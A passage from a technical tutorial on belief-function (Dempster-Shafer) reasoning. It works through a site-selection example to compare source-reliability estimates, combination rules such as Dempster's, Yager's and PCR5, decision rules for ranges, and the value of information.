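A source can also be informative but untruthful. In Pichon's simplest version, an untruthful source reports the opposite of what it knows, either deliberately or through a fault such as a wiring error. If the engineer's report has probability t of being truthful, the mass on sound ground is 0.3 + 0.2t and the pignistic probability is 0.4 + 0.2t. A ties with B only if the report is certain to be reversed (t = 0). The cautious authority drops A when t is below 0.5.

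The same reliability can lead to different conclusions depending on what an unreliable source does. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) discusses 21 models of such sources, for questions with two possible answers and sources that are independent given the true answer. Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.8 says without qualification that the ground is sound, and the prior odds are even. If an unreliable source answers at random, saying "sound" half the time, the probability that the ground is sound is 0.9. If it lies, the probability is 0.8. With two such sources in agreement, the probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.94. Whoever supplies a reliability should therefore also say what the source does when it is unreliable.

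### Estimating reliability

The most direct evidence of a source's reliability is its past reports on cases with known outcomes. Elouedi, Mellouli and Smets (2004) choose the reliability that brings the pignistic probabilities from the discounted reports as close as possible to those outcomes. Mercier and colleagues repeat a small example in which two sensors classify four targets as airplanes, helicopters or rockets. The 2004 method gives the sensors reliabilities of 0.34 and 0.48, whereas contextual discounting gives both full reliability except when the target is an airplane.

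When Mercier and colleagues then fit the contextual reliabilities to the sensors' combined result, the second sensor's reliability for helicopters falls from 1 to 0. They warn that four cases are too few to interpret, and that separate and joint estimates serve different purposes. Even so, an analyst who plans to combine sources should be wary of reliabilities estimated one source at a time.

For the site decision, even a long record might not be enough to estimate the engineer's reliability, r. Suppose the engineer has reported the same masses on many earlier sites. The method of Elouedi and colleagues chooses r so that 0.5 + 0.1r equals the share of those sites that proved sound. A share of 60% gives a reliability of 1, and 58% gives 0.8, the cautious authority's threshold. To estimate r with a standard error of 0.1, the authority would need records from about 2,400 sites, because the engineer's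 report is so close to even odds that a good engineer and a useless one would have similar records. If the reports had implied a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, about 60 sites would be enough.

The choice of formula also matters. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (2025) takes 1 minus half the average squared error on past cases, multiplies it by the share of mass that the current report commits to anything more specific than "unknown", and takes the square root of the product. If 60% of the engineer's earlier sites proved sound, exactly as the reports implied, the result is √(0.76 × 0.8) = 0.78. Elouedi and colleagues' method gives 1 for the same record, so the two formulas lead a cautious authority to different sites. For this purpose, 0.78 seems too harsh, because it penalises the engineer for the undecided 0.2, which the report already includes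 as ignorance.

*Synergistic Fusion of Multi-Source Knowledge via Evidence Theory for High-Entropy Alloy Discovery* (2025) sets a source's reliability equal to its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, on cases held back from training. This is convenient and may be good enough for ranking sources, but a source that guesses at random on a balanced yes-or-no question scores about 0.5, whereas its reliability in Smets's sense is zero.

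When outcomes are unknown, analysts often infer a source's reliability from its agreement with other sources. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) gives a source a lower reliability the more it conflicts with the others, and *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) describes several formulas of this type. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) combines current conflict with reliabilities learned from past decisions in similar contexts. *A Consistency-Specificity Trade-Off to Select Source Behavior in Information Fusion* instead selects an assumption about how the sources behave by weighing the consistency of the combined result against its specificity.

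Strictly, Shafer's theory doesn't allow this use of conflict, because the analyst is supposed to judge reliability as if nobody had seen the reports. Cohen objects that people sensibly trust two experts less once they flatly contradict each other. That seems right, but conflict alone doesn't show which expert is wrong. If most of the experts rely on the same bad map, the only careful surveyor will look unreliable.

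Agreement between sources can also be too weak a signal to be useful. Sulc trained a neural network to set the reliability of each of its internal sources based on how much they disagreed, then fed one source corrupted data. The network ranked that source lowest in every run but still gave it a reliability above 0.9999. Sulc attributes this to all the sources using the same underlying features, and says independent sources would be a fairer test.

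Only one engineer has assessed the ground under A, so the authority has no other assessment to compare with the engineer's. If the authority is cautious, the most useful records to ask for are those of past sites that turned out to be unsound, because they show how often the engineer noticed the problem.

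## Testing the combination rule and the decision rule

Suppose the authority gets a second opinion on the ground under A. The engineer put 0.5 on "sound" and 0.3 on "unsound", leaving 0.2 undecided. A geologist now puts 0.55 on "unsound" and leaves 0.45 undecided. The authority needs a combination rule to merge the two experts' masses. If the merged masses still give A a range of average totals instead of a single figure, the authority also needs a decision rule to compare that range with B's 61. Changing either rule can change which site wins.

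### Where the conflicting mass goes

Most combination rules begin by multiplying the masses and intersecting the sets, as the unnormalised rule did for the old borehole record.

| | Geologist: unsound (0.55) | Geologist: undecided (0.45) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer: sound (0.5) | contradiction, 0.275 | sound, 0.225 |
| Engineer: unsound (0.3) | unsound, 0.165 | unsound, 0.135 |
| Engineer: undecided (0.2) | unsound, 0.11 | undecided, 0.09 |

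Let m₁₂(X) be the mass that set X collects in this way, and K the mass on contradictions, here 0.275. Four common rules for the final mass of a non-empty set X are:

- Dempster's rule: m(X) = m₁₂(X) / (1 − K)
- Yager's rule: m(X) = m₁₂(X) for every X except Ω, and m(Ω) = m₁₂(Ω) + K
- Averaging: m(X) = (m₁(X) + m₂(X)) / 2
- Proportional conflict redistribution (PCR5): m(X) = m₁₂(X) + the sum, over all sets Y that share no member with X, of m₁(X)²m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)²m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y))

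Dempster's rule, the normalised rule, in effect shares the conflict among the surviving sets in proportion to their masses. Yager's rule moves the conflict to "unknown". Averaging does not multiply the masses together, so it produces no conflict. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* sets out PCR5, which returns each contradictory product to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to their original masses. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* points out that "unknown" gets no share because it contradicts nothing. Here the 0.275 came from 0.5 on "sound" and 0.55 on "unsound", so PCR5 returns 0.131 to "sound" and 0.144 to "unsound".

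| Rule | Sound | Unsound | Undecided | Pignistic probability of sound | A's average total | Best site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0.310 | 0.566 | 0.124 | 0.372 | 60.59 | B |
| Yager | 0.225 | 0.410 | 0.365 | 0.4075 | 61.11 | A |
| Averaging | 0.250 | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.4125 | 61.19 | A |
| PCR5 | 0.356 | 0.554 | 0.090 | 0.401 | 61.01 | A |

The switching value is 0.4, so Dempster's rule picks B and the other rules pick A, PCR5 by about 0.01 points. For the three rules that multiply, the choice depends on how much of the conflicting mass of 0.275 goes to sound ground. Without that mass, sound ground has a pignistic share of 0.27, so it needs another 0.13, or 47.3% of the conflicting mass, to reach 0.4. Dempster's rule in effect gives it 37%, PCR5 47.6%, and Yager's rule 50% once the authority splits the unknown mass equally.

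Each rule has a switching value for the mass the geologist puts on "unsound", above which B wins. It is 0.50 under Dempster's rule, 0.552 under PCR5, 0.571 under Yager's rule and 0.60 under averaging. A geologist who rounds to the nearest 0.05 can't be expected to distinguish 0.55 from 0.552, so the PCR5 result in favour of A carries very little weight.

The authority should not decide by counting how many rules favour each site either, because the count depends on which rules are included. Moalla Frikha and Frikha (2021), in *A PROMETHEE II-BELIEF Approach for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Problems with Incomplete Information*, describe a known weakness of averaging, which does not converge toward certainty as agreeing reports accumulate. If two independent sources each put 0.9 on sound ground, their average is still 0.9, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.99. Catherine Murphy therefore proposed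 in 2000 that analysts average first and then apply Dempster's rule to the average. For site A this means combining the average with itself once, which gives a probability of 0.353 and so selects B. Adding this defensible rule changes the count from 3–1 to 3–2.

With three or more sources, the result can also depend on the order in which they are combined. If the authority brings back the borehole record (0.4 on "unsound", 0.6 undecided), Yager's rule assigns 0.29 to sound ground when the record is combined last, but 0.34 when the authority first combines it with the geologist's report. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order.

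The size of K is a poor warning of any of this. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* argues that the mass on the empty set is not really a conflict between sources. For example, combining the engineer's report with an exact copy of itself gives a K of 0.30, which is higher than the K from combining it with the geologist's report, even though the engineer and the geologist disagree.

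### Zadeh's two doctors

The example of the photograph that might show a field, a forest or a building is a version of the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, which Lotfi Zadeh published in 1979. In the original, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a belief mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Dempster's rule gives the tumour a mass of 1 because, as *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates, it divides the mass on the doctors' only agreement, 0.0001, by 1 − 0.9999. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), a guide to a rival theory of belief functions, notes that the result is 1 however small the doctors' two masses on the tumour are, as long as neither is zero.

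Averaging gives the tumour a mass of 0.01, and PCR5 gives it 0.0003. Yager's rule gives it 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to "unknown". If an analyst then converts the Yager result to pignistic probabilities, the tumour still ranks first, with 0.3334 against 0.3333 for each of the other diagnoses.

According to *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, people usually explain the result by saying either that the list of diseases is wrongly treated as complete or that the doctors are unreliable. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) takes the second view, arguing that Dempster's rule assumes fully reliable experts, so an analyst who doubts the doctors should discount their reports before combining them. As with the photograph, even slight doubt removes the certainty.

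In 2005 Rolf Haenni blamed the model. R Project's *Zadeh Example* builds on this reply. The first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, so the analyst should not treat their silence as proof against those diseases. If the patient has what one doctor *or* the other diagnosed, "meningitis or concussion" gets a mass of 0.98, and the odds against a tumour are about 50 to 1. *DSmT* correctly objects that Haenni solves a modified example instead of the original. In the original, though, neither doctor can be wrong. One has ruled out concussion and the other meningitis, so a tumour is the only disease left, and Dempster's rule gives the right answer.

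So the zeros distort the result more than the tiny masses do. If each doctor moves 0.001 from their favoured disease to the one they had excluded, Dempster's rule gives the tumour about 0.05 instead of 1. An analyst who uses this rule should look for every possibility that a source has excluded, and replace the zero with a small mass to see how the result changes.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. The circuit had three lamps, one per disease, and two branches whose currents matched the doctors' masses, here 0.9 and 0.1. With both branches on, the lamps took 45%, 45% and 10% of the current. This matches averaging exactly and is close to PCR5, which gives 0.486, 0.486 and 0.028. Dezert and his colleagues conclude that Dempster's rule disagrees with nature. But currents add, so the circuit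 computes an average by design, and the result doesn't show how to merge two opinions about a single unknown fact.

They give a better example, in which the conflict can be as low as anyone likes. The first doctor puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on "meningitis or concussion". The second puts 0.7 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.2 on a tumour, and leaves 0.1 undecided. Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's masses unchanged, so the second doctor's opinion has no effect. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) concludes from such a case that high conflict can't be the whole problem. Once again, the first doctor has completely excluded the tumour, and the second has no evidence that separates meningitis from concussion.

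For the ground under A, ordinary doubt about the experts is enough to reverse the choice under Dempster's rule. A wins again if the geologist's reliability is below 0.91 and the engineer's is 1, or if both have the same reliability and it is below 0.75.

### Decision rules for ranges

With the engineer's report alone, A's average total ranged from 62.5 to 65.5. The whole range was above B's 61, so no reasonable decision rule could have chosen B. With the geologist's report added, a reasonable rule could choose B.

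| Combination rule | A's range | By worst case | By pignistic expectation | By best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 59.7 to 61.5 | B | B | A |
| Yager | 58.4 to 63.9 | B | A | A |
| Averaging | 58.8 to 63.6 | B | A | A |
| PCR5 | 60.3 to 61.7 | B | A | A |

The cautious authority applied the worst-case rule to the engineer's report. The best-case rule instead ranks options by their highest average totals. *Interval dominance* is more demanding, because an option beats another only if its lowest average total is at least the other's highest. Under all four combination rules, A's range lies above C's 56 and contains B's 61, so interval dominance eliminates C and keeps A and B. This may not help an authority that has to build somewhere, but it accurately reflects what the two reports establish.

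Denœux compares such rules on four shares whose returns depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. With no evidence about the scenarios, each share is best under at least one of five standard rules. Denœux then adds some partial evidence, which gives the shares these average returns:

| Share | Lowest average | Highest average | Pignistic average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 29.0 | 35.6 | 31.8 |
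| Second | 30.2 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| Third | 2.8 | 49.7 | 21.8 |
| Fourth | 22.3 | 49.3 | 33.4 |

The second share now has the best result on all three measures. Interval dominance still eliminates nothing, because all the ranges overlap. It is too strict, since it compares the shares' returns under different probability distributions. Peter Walley's maximality rule compares them under the same distribution, and keeps an option unless some rival does better under every distribution the evidence allows. It keeps the second share, and also the first, which would beat the second by 1.2 if all the undecided mass went to the third scenario. For sites A and B, the two rules agree, because B's average does not depend on the ground under A.

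A weakness of pignistic expectation is that its equal shares depend on how finely the analyst describes the possibilities. If the analyst replaces "unsound" with "soft clay" and "hidden cavity", sound ground gets a third of the undecided mass instead of half, even though neither expert has learned anything. Its probability falls to 0.352 under Dempster's rule, 0.347 under Yager's, 0.358 under averaging and 0.386 under PCR5, and B wins under all four. With the engineer's report alone, the same split would lower the probability only from 0.6 to 0.567, and A would keep its lead. Denœux calls the choice of possibilities a critical design issue that people often overlook, and cites Nic Wilson's result that the pignistic expectation ranges from the worst case to the best across all ways of splitting them.

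### Sweeping the weight on the worst case

Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, argues that when the evidence is insufficient, no theory can recommend an action without a further assumption, and that analysts should keep this assumption strictly apart from the evidence. Strat's own assumption is a single number. Let α be the weight on the worst case:

V = α × (lowest average total) + (1 − α) × (highest average total)

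Strat interprets α as the probability that whatever is still ambiguous will turn out badly. At α = 1 the formula is the worst-case rule, and at α = 0 it is the best-case rule. Some writers put the weight α on the best case instead, so the analyst should check which convention a source uses before taking a value from it.

To sweep α, the analyst draws V for each option as α runs from 0 to 1. These are straight lines, and the best option changes where the top two cross. B's line is flat at 61, so A ties with it at

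α = (A's highest − 61) / (A's highest − A's lowest)

This gives 0.28 under Dempster's rule, 0.51 under PCR5, 0.52 under Yager's rule and 0.54 under averaging. A wins when α is below these values. So an authority with α below 0.28 should choose A, and one with α above 0.54 should choose B, whichever of the four rules it prefers. With only two possibilities, pignistic expectation is the same as α = 0.5, which is just below three of these values, so A's three wins in the table are narrow.

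Xu (2013), in *A Decision Calculus for Belief Functions in Valuation-Based Systems*, applies the mixture to Strat's example of an oil prospector. A dry hole loses $70,000, a wet one earns $50,000 and a soaking one earns $200,000. A test can come out red (dry), yellow (dry or wet) or green (wet or soaking). With equal weights, drilling after a yellow result is worth 0.5 × (−$70,000) + 0.5 × $50,000 = −$10,000, so the prospector should not drill. (Xu's text says to drill, but Xu's table shows the loss.) Varying α, the weight on the worse outcome, changes the decision only after a yellow result, when the prospector should drill if α is below 0.42. The prospector never drills after red and always drills after green.

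Jean-Yves Jaffray, whose work Denœux reviews, defines α as the answer to a question that an analyst could ask the authority. *If a site's total is known only to lie between 55 and 70, what probability of 55 would make a gamble between 55 and 70 equally attractive?* Jaffray also argues for the mixture over pignistic expectation. If one set of outcomes has both a better worst member and a better best member than another, it seems reasonable to prefer it when nothing else is known. Anyone who accepts this condition, along with the usual conditions for expected utility, has to judge a set by its two extremes alone. Pignistic expectation gives each member an equal share, which breaks the condition as soon as a set has three members.

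### The evidential reasoning approach

So far the belief functions have described one fact, and a weighted mean has done the rest. Some methods use them for the whole ranking. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Evidence Theory and Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis*, describe one of these, the *evidential reasoning approach*. Each criterion gives an option a spread of belief over common grades, such as 0.25 on "high" and 0.69 on "top", and may leave some belief unassigned. The analyst then

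1. multiplies each belief by the criterion's weight w and sets 1 − w aside,
2. combines the criteria by multiplying and rescaling, as in Dempster's rule,
3. removes whatever set-aside mass remains at the end and scales up the rest,
4. attaches a value to each grade and averages, which gives a range if any belief is still unassigned.

The first step looks like discounting, but the 1 − w represents how much the other criteria can still affect the result, not ignorance about the option.

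Yang and colleagues rerun Zadeh's example with seven pairs of weights. The disputed diagnosis stays at 0.01 with every pair. Equal weights give 0.495 to each of the other two diagnoses, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them 0.685 and 0.305. These results are more sensible than those from Dempster's rule, but the weights work differently than in the weighted mean. When two criteria fully disagree, the method squares the ratio of their weights, so a ratio of 1.5 between the weights becomes 2.25 between the results, and a ratio of 4 (weights of 0.8 and 0.2) becomes 16.

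This helps a site that is strong on the heaviest criterion. With two grades worth 0 and 100, a score of 80 means a belief of 0.8 in the top grade. Under the present weights, A totals 68.4, B 63.3 and C 56.5. A's lead over B has grown from 3 points to 5, and B now overtakes A only if the probability of sound ground falls below about 0.29, instead of 0.4. All four combination rules give a higher probability than that, so an authority using this method would choose A whichever rule it applied to the two reports. This is a good reason to test the aggregation method and the combination rule together.

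The published test of the approach varies the grade values. A car manufacturer wanted to rank four customer requests, and two surveys had rated them on seven criteria with five grades, from "no priority" to "top". With one fixed set of grade values, the scores were 0.92 for request C, 0.89 for B, 0.84 for D and 0.75 for A. Yang and colleagues then let the grade values vary, requiring only that each grade be worth slightly more than the one below. For each pair of requests, they used a linear program to find the values most favourable to the lower-scoring one. C and B still ranked above D, and D above A, but the researchers could not rank C against B until they assumed that a step up from a low grade is worth more than a step up from a high one.

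Some of these results are close. With the most favourable values, A falls short of D by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights on the two surveys stayed at two thirds and one third throughout. The analyst should vary these first, because the method strongly amplifies weights, and should also vary the way scores become grades.

### COWA-ER

In *Cautious OWA and Evidential Reasoning for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Tacnet and Dezert propose a method, COWA-ER, so that the decision maker doesn't have to choose a degree of optimism. It computes each option's worst-case and best-case expected payoffs, the two extremes of the ordered weighted average (OWA), and divides them all by the largest one. This gives each option an interval from a to b between 0 and 1. The method treats each interval as a report on which option is best, with a mass of a on "this one", 1 − b on "one of the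 others" and b − a undecided. It then combines these reports with the PCR5 rule and chooses the option with the most support.

Their example has four options.

| Option | Worst case | Best case | Pignistic probability after PCR5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.2 | 10.9 | 0.313 |
| Second | 3.8 | 11.4 | 0.186 |
| Third | 4.8 | 11.2 | 0.230 |
| Fourth | 5.2 | 13.2 | 0.271 |

The first option is best by the worst case and the fourth by the best case. After combination with PCR5, the first has the highest belief, plausibility and pignistic probability. Tacnet and Dezert say this removes the ambiguity, though they add that it probably won't happen in every problem. When α is varied on the same intervals, the fourth option wins for every α below 0.70. COWA-ER's choice of the first option therefore suits a fairly pessimistic decision maker, but the method doesn't check whether the actual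 decision maker is pessimistic.

They say that other combination rules could replace PCR5 but do not try any. With Dempster's rule, the first option keeps the highest belief and pignistic probability, but the fourth has the higher plausibility, 0.47 against 0.44, so the best option again depends on the measure. Adding 6 to every payoff removes this ambiguity, although it leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged. An analyst who uses COWA-ER should therefore vary the combination rule, the zero of the payoff scale and the measure of support used to choose an option.

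The conversion into masses is harder to defend than any of these choices, because a payoff close to the maximum is not evidence that the option is the best one. For the three sites, A's range under Yager's rule is 58.4 to 63.9. C's total of 56 is below that range, yet it becomes a mass of 0.88 on "C is best". With Dempster's rule in the combining step, B ends up with 0.53, A with 0.29 and C with 0.18.

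### Choosing the rules before seeing the result

An analyst who has seen both 0.372 and 0.401 can make a reasonable case for either. The analyst should therefore choose the rules before seeing the results, based on what the authority is prepared to assume about its sources.

1. **Write down the possibilities.** Pignistic probabilities depend on this list, so nobody should split or merge its entries later without recalculating.
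2. **Choose the combination rule from the sources.** If both experts are reliable and worked independently, use Dempster's rule. If their reliability is in doubt, discount first. If they worked from the same soil samples, average, because Dempster's rule would count the samples twice. If at least one is right but nobody knows which, use the "or" rule from the reply to Zadeh, which takes unions of sets instead of intersections. Yager's rule suits an authority that regards any contradiction as a sign that it knows nothing. It is harder to name an assumption about the experts that would lead to PCR5, so it makes more sense as an alternative to test than as a first choice.
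3. **Choose the decision rule from the authority's attitude.** Jaffray's question gives α. An authority that refuses to name a figure can use maximality and accept that two sites may remain.
4. **Calculate the result, then repeat it with the other rules.** Report each conclusion together with the rules under which it holds.

Suppose the authority believes that the engineer and the geologist are both reliable and worked independently, and it answers 0.5 to Jaffray's question. B then wins by 0.4 points under Dempster's rule. The report should add that A would win if the geologist's reliability were below 0.91, if α were below 0.28, or if the authority assumed only that at least one of the two experts is right. (The "or" rule gives sound ground a probability of 0.4175, within a range from 0 to 0.835.) C is not the best site under any combination rule or any decision rule applied directly to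 the average totals, because B's 61 beats C's 56 whatever the ground under A is like. The choice between A and B does depend on the rules, and before arguing further about them the authority could ask how much it would gain, even in the worst case, from finding out what the ground is like.

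## Working out what a more precise input would be worth

An authority that can afford only one more expert should hire a cost estimator for B rather than an ecologist for C, even though C's environment score is more uncertain (60 or 100) than B's cost score (50 or 70). C totals only 60 even with the higher environment score, while A averages 64, so the authority would build on A whatever the ecologist found. But B totals 66 with the higher cost score, so the cost estimator's finding could lead the authority to switch from A to B.

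A more precise input is worth something only if one of its possible values would change the choice. How much it is worth depends on how likely that value is and how much better the new choice would be.

### Perfect, partial and sample information

The *value of information* is the expected gain in the chosen option's total from learning something before choosing. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024), in *The value of perfect information for the problem*, trace the idea to a 1926 note by Frank Ramsey. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard described perfect information as clairvoyance. Its value is the most someone should pay a clairvoyant, who is always right, to answer a question before they choose.

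Let x stand for all the unknown facts together, V(a, x) for the total of option a when the facts are x, and E for an average over whatever remains unknown. Without further information, the best the authority can do is choose the option with the highest average total, which is 64. The three standard measures subtract this from what it could expect if it learned something first:

- Expected value of perfect information, from learning every fact: EVPI = E[max over a of V(a, x)] − max over a of E[V(a, x)]
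- Expected value of partial perfect information, from learning one fact z: EVPPI(z) = E[max over a of E[V(a, x) | z]] − max over a of E[V(a, x)]
- Expected value of sample information (EVSI), from seeing data y that bear on the facts without settling them: the same formula as EVPPI, with y in place of z

According to the engineer's report, the ground under A is sound with probability 0.6. If the authority learns that the ground is sound, it keeps A and gets 70. If it learns that the ground is unsound, A is worth only 55, so it switches to B and gets 61 on average. Its expected total is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 61 = 66.4, which is 2.4 points more than the 64 it expects from A without the information.

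| What the authority learns | Answer that changes the choice | Probability of that answer | Gain from switching | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's ground | unsound | 0.4 | 61 − 55 = 6 | 2.4 |
| B's cost | turns out well | 0.5 | 66 − 64 = 2 | 1.0 |
| C's environment | none | 0 | none | 0 |

Learning all three facts is worth 2.8 points, which is less than 2.4 + 1.0. This is because good news about B's cost alone would make the authority leave A even when the ground is sound, which would be a mistake because A then totals 70 and B only 66. If the authority also knows the ground, it avoids this mistake and gains less from the news about B. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that a group of inputs can also be worth more than the sum of the separate values. An analyst therefore has to calculate the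 value for the group as a whole.

Sample information is worth at most as much as perfect information about the same fact. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) illustrates this with a model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. A trial with 20 patients in each arm is worth about £97 per patient, one with 150 is worth £243, and one with 2,000 is worth £320. Knowing the treatment's effect exactly would be worth about £329. Similarly, any investigation of A's ground can be worth at most 2.4 points, and the opinion of an engineer who might be mistaken is worth less.

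Some ceilings can't be reached because nobody can learn the fact in time. Straub and colleagues compare three systems that protect against an uncertain future load, such as a flood. They find that knowing everything, including the future load, would be worth €2.3 million, but that everything research could reveal would be worth only €0.92 million. They recommend reporting the smaller figure. If B's cost depended on next year's steel price, the 1.0 in the table would likewise be the value of a forecast that no expert could supply.

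### How likely, and with what effect

The authority would choose the wrong expert if it relied on older sensitivity measures. B's cost looks more critical by distance to the switching value, because its score has to move 6 points and A's safety score 10. B's cost also ranks first by the probability that the answer changes the choice, at 0.5 against 0.4. But learning about the ground is worth more than twice as much as learning B's cost, because switching gains 6 points if the ground is unsound and 2 if B's cost is low.

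Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, used medical decisions to argue that this fault is general. Measures based on distance or probability ignore the change in payoff, which is often small, so they can greatly overstate how sensitive a decision is. Information value is the probability that the decision changes multiplied by the average gain when it does. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, say an analyst should ask "How likely and with what effect?" The table above uses the same two factors.

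The example in Felli and Hazen's 1999 paper is a published analysis of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the lower throat. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, gave 108 additional weeks of survival, adjusted for quality of life. The original analysts varied the inputs and judged the choice sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen gave the inputs probability distributions and found that perfect information about any one of those five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged. Perfect information about all the inputs together was worth about six weeks.

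Felli and Hazen call these errors "false" and "missed" sensitivity, but a sensitivity is false only if information value is the right standard, which is what they are trying to show. They also had to construct the distributions themselves, partly from informal comments in the original paper. So the cancer example shows that the measures can give very different results, but the case for information value rests on the argument about payoffs. If the authority wants a good site and does not care how often it changes its mind, the analysis has to count the 6 points and the 2.

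The probability that an input changes the decision is still useful for explaining a result, and Straub and colleagues get it as a by-product of the same calculation. In their comparison of protection systems, the typical size of the load and the strength of the cheapest system are almost equally likely to change the decision (0.37 and 0.36), but knowing the load's typical size is worth €336,000 and knowing the strength is worth €459,000.

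### Large variance and no value

Switzerland's search for a place to bury nuclear waste shows that an input can strongly affect a model's output without affecting the choice. Three regions were still in the running, and erosion was one of 13 criteria. Geologists modelled the probability that erosion would expose the repository within a million years. The rate at which the rock rises explains much of the variance in this probability at every site. But faster uplift raises the probability at all three sites, and the region called Nördlich Lägern still has the lowest. Learning the uplift rate is therefore worth nothing for choosing a site by this criterion. Straub and colleagues found a value of zero for every other uncertain input too, so more research on these inputs would not have changed which site came out best on erosion.

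A planned flood basin on the Danube in Bavaria shows how the value of information changes with the decision while variance stays the same. In an intermediate version of the model, the basin costs €41.8 million and prevents damage worth €48.5 million, so the best decision is to build it. The most valuable thing to learn is the ratio of indirect to direct damage, which explains 34% of the variance. Learning it is worth €215,000. Uncertainty about the height of the dikes explains 5% of the variance, and resolving it is worth about €200.

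These figures use a discount rate of 2% a year. At 1%, future benefits count for more and the basin is €27.7 million ahead. No plausible finding about any input would then reverse the decision, so all the information values drop to almost zero, while the variance-based indices stay the same. Information is worth most at about 2.5%, where the basin only just breaks even.

Variance gives the right answer for one kind of decision. Suppose an engineer has to choose a capacity as close as possible to an uncertain demand, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Straub and colleagues show that an input's first-order index then equals its information value divided by the value of perfect information. This equality doesn't hold for the choice among three sites. B's cost has an index of zero when the output is "A is best", yet learning it is worth a point because the authority doesn't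 know the state of the ground.

### Getting the values from a simulation

An analyst who has already simulated a large model does not need to run it again. The method that Straub and colleagues recommend for choosing among separate options works like this:

1. Draw many sets of inputs and record every option's total for each set.
2. For the input of interest, fit a curve for each option that predicts its total from that input alone.
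3. In each draw, choose the option whose curve is highest at the value drawn.
4. Average the recorded totals of the chosen options, and subtract the average total of the option that is best without further information.

The curves are used only to choose an option, and the gain is calculated from the simulated totals, so errors in the curves affect the estimated gain less. For the flood basin, 200 simulated sets and straight-line fits were enough for a first estimate.

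For a small model, finding the switching value already involves most of the calculation needed to value a more precise input. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012), which covers a method for evaluating decisions on a computer, derives both the range over which the best option stays best and the value of information from the same set of derivatives. In the example of A's ground, both come from the lines for A's and B's average totals, which cross at p = 0.4, where p is again the probability of sound ground. At p = 0, B is 6 points ahead, so switching to B gains 6 points.

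### Two requests to the engineer

If the authority asks the engineer to be more precise about the ground, it might want the engineer to divide the undecided mass of 0.2 between "sound" and "unsound", or to find out whether the ground is sound.

Asking the engineer to divide the mass is worth nothing, because the probability of sound ground stays between 0.5 and 0.7 under any division, and A stays ahead of B. Finding out whether the ground is sound would move the probability to 0 or 1. An answer of "unsound" would change the choice, so this request is worth 2.4 points.

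An engineer who divides the mass without re-examining the ground has also learned nothing new about it. A report of 0.62 would look more exact than one of 0.5 to 0.7, but the authority would know less about what the evidence supports.

Knowing how to divide the undecided mass is worth something if the range of probabilities contains the switching value. When the authority adds the geologist's report by Dempster's rule, the probability of sound ground runs from 0.310 to 0.434, and B is best at the pignistic probability of 0.372. If the experts had good reason to assign all the undecided mass to "sound", A would be half a point ahead. Knowing the division could therefore gain at most half a point, while learning the state of the ground would now be worth 9 × 0.372, or about 3.3 points.

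### Pinching

*Pinching* is a way to rank inputs when the analyst knows only their ranges. The analyst replaces one imprecise input with a single value, recalculates the output and measures how much its interval shrinks. In the site example, A's total ranges from 55 to 70 and B's from 56 to 66, so A's lead over B ranges from −11 to 14, a width of 25 points. Fixing A's safety score cuts that width by 60%, to 10 points, and fixing B's cost score cuts it by 40%, to 15 points. Fixing C's environment score doesn't change the width, although it removes all the uncertainty in C's total.

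The ranking here agrees with the information values, but the percentages leave out what an authority needs to know. The result for A's safety score is the same 60% whatever value the analyst pinches it to:

| A's safety score fixed at | A's lead over B | Reduction in width | Choice between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 (sound ground) | 4 to 14 | 60% | A |
| 40 (the average) | −2 to 8 | 60% | open |
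| 10 (unsound ground) | −11 to −1 | 60% | B |

An analyst should pinch an input to the values that could actually be found, rather than to their average, and check whether the interval still contains zero. Here, pinching to the average leaves the choice open, even though either score the authority could discover would settle it.

Even then, pinching does not account for how likely a finding is or how much would be gained from it. It also overrates the request to divide the undecided mass. If the engineer gives 0.6 instead of a range from 0.5 to 0.7, the interval for A's average total shrinks from 3 points wide to a single value. That is a perfect result by this measure, even though the engineer's answer cannot change the choice.

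### When the probability is itself a range

The value of 2.4 depends on the pignistic probability of 0.6, but the engineer's credal set contains every probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Iskandar distinguishes two quantities an analyst might report here.

One approach is to calculate the ordinary value of information at each probability in the credal set and report the lowest and highest values. This range shows how much the result depends on which single probability the analyst picks.

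The other is the value to someone who follows a stated decision rule. Under the worst-case rule, which the cautious authority uses, it is

the lowest expected total with the information − the best total that a single option can guarantee without it

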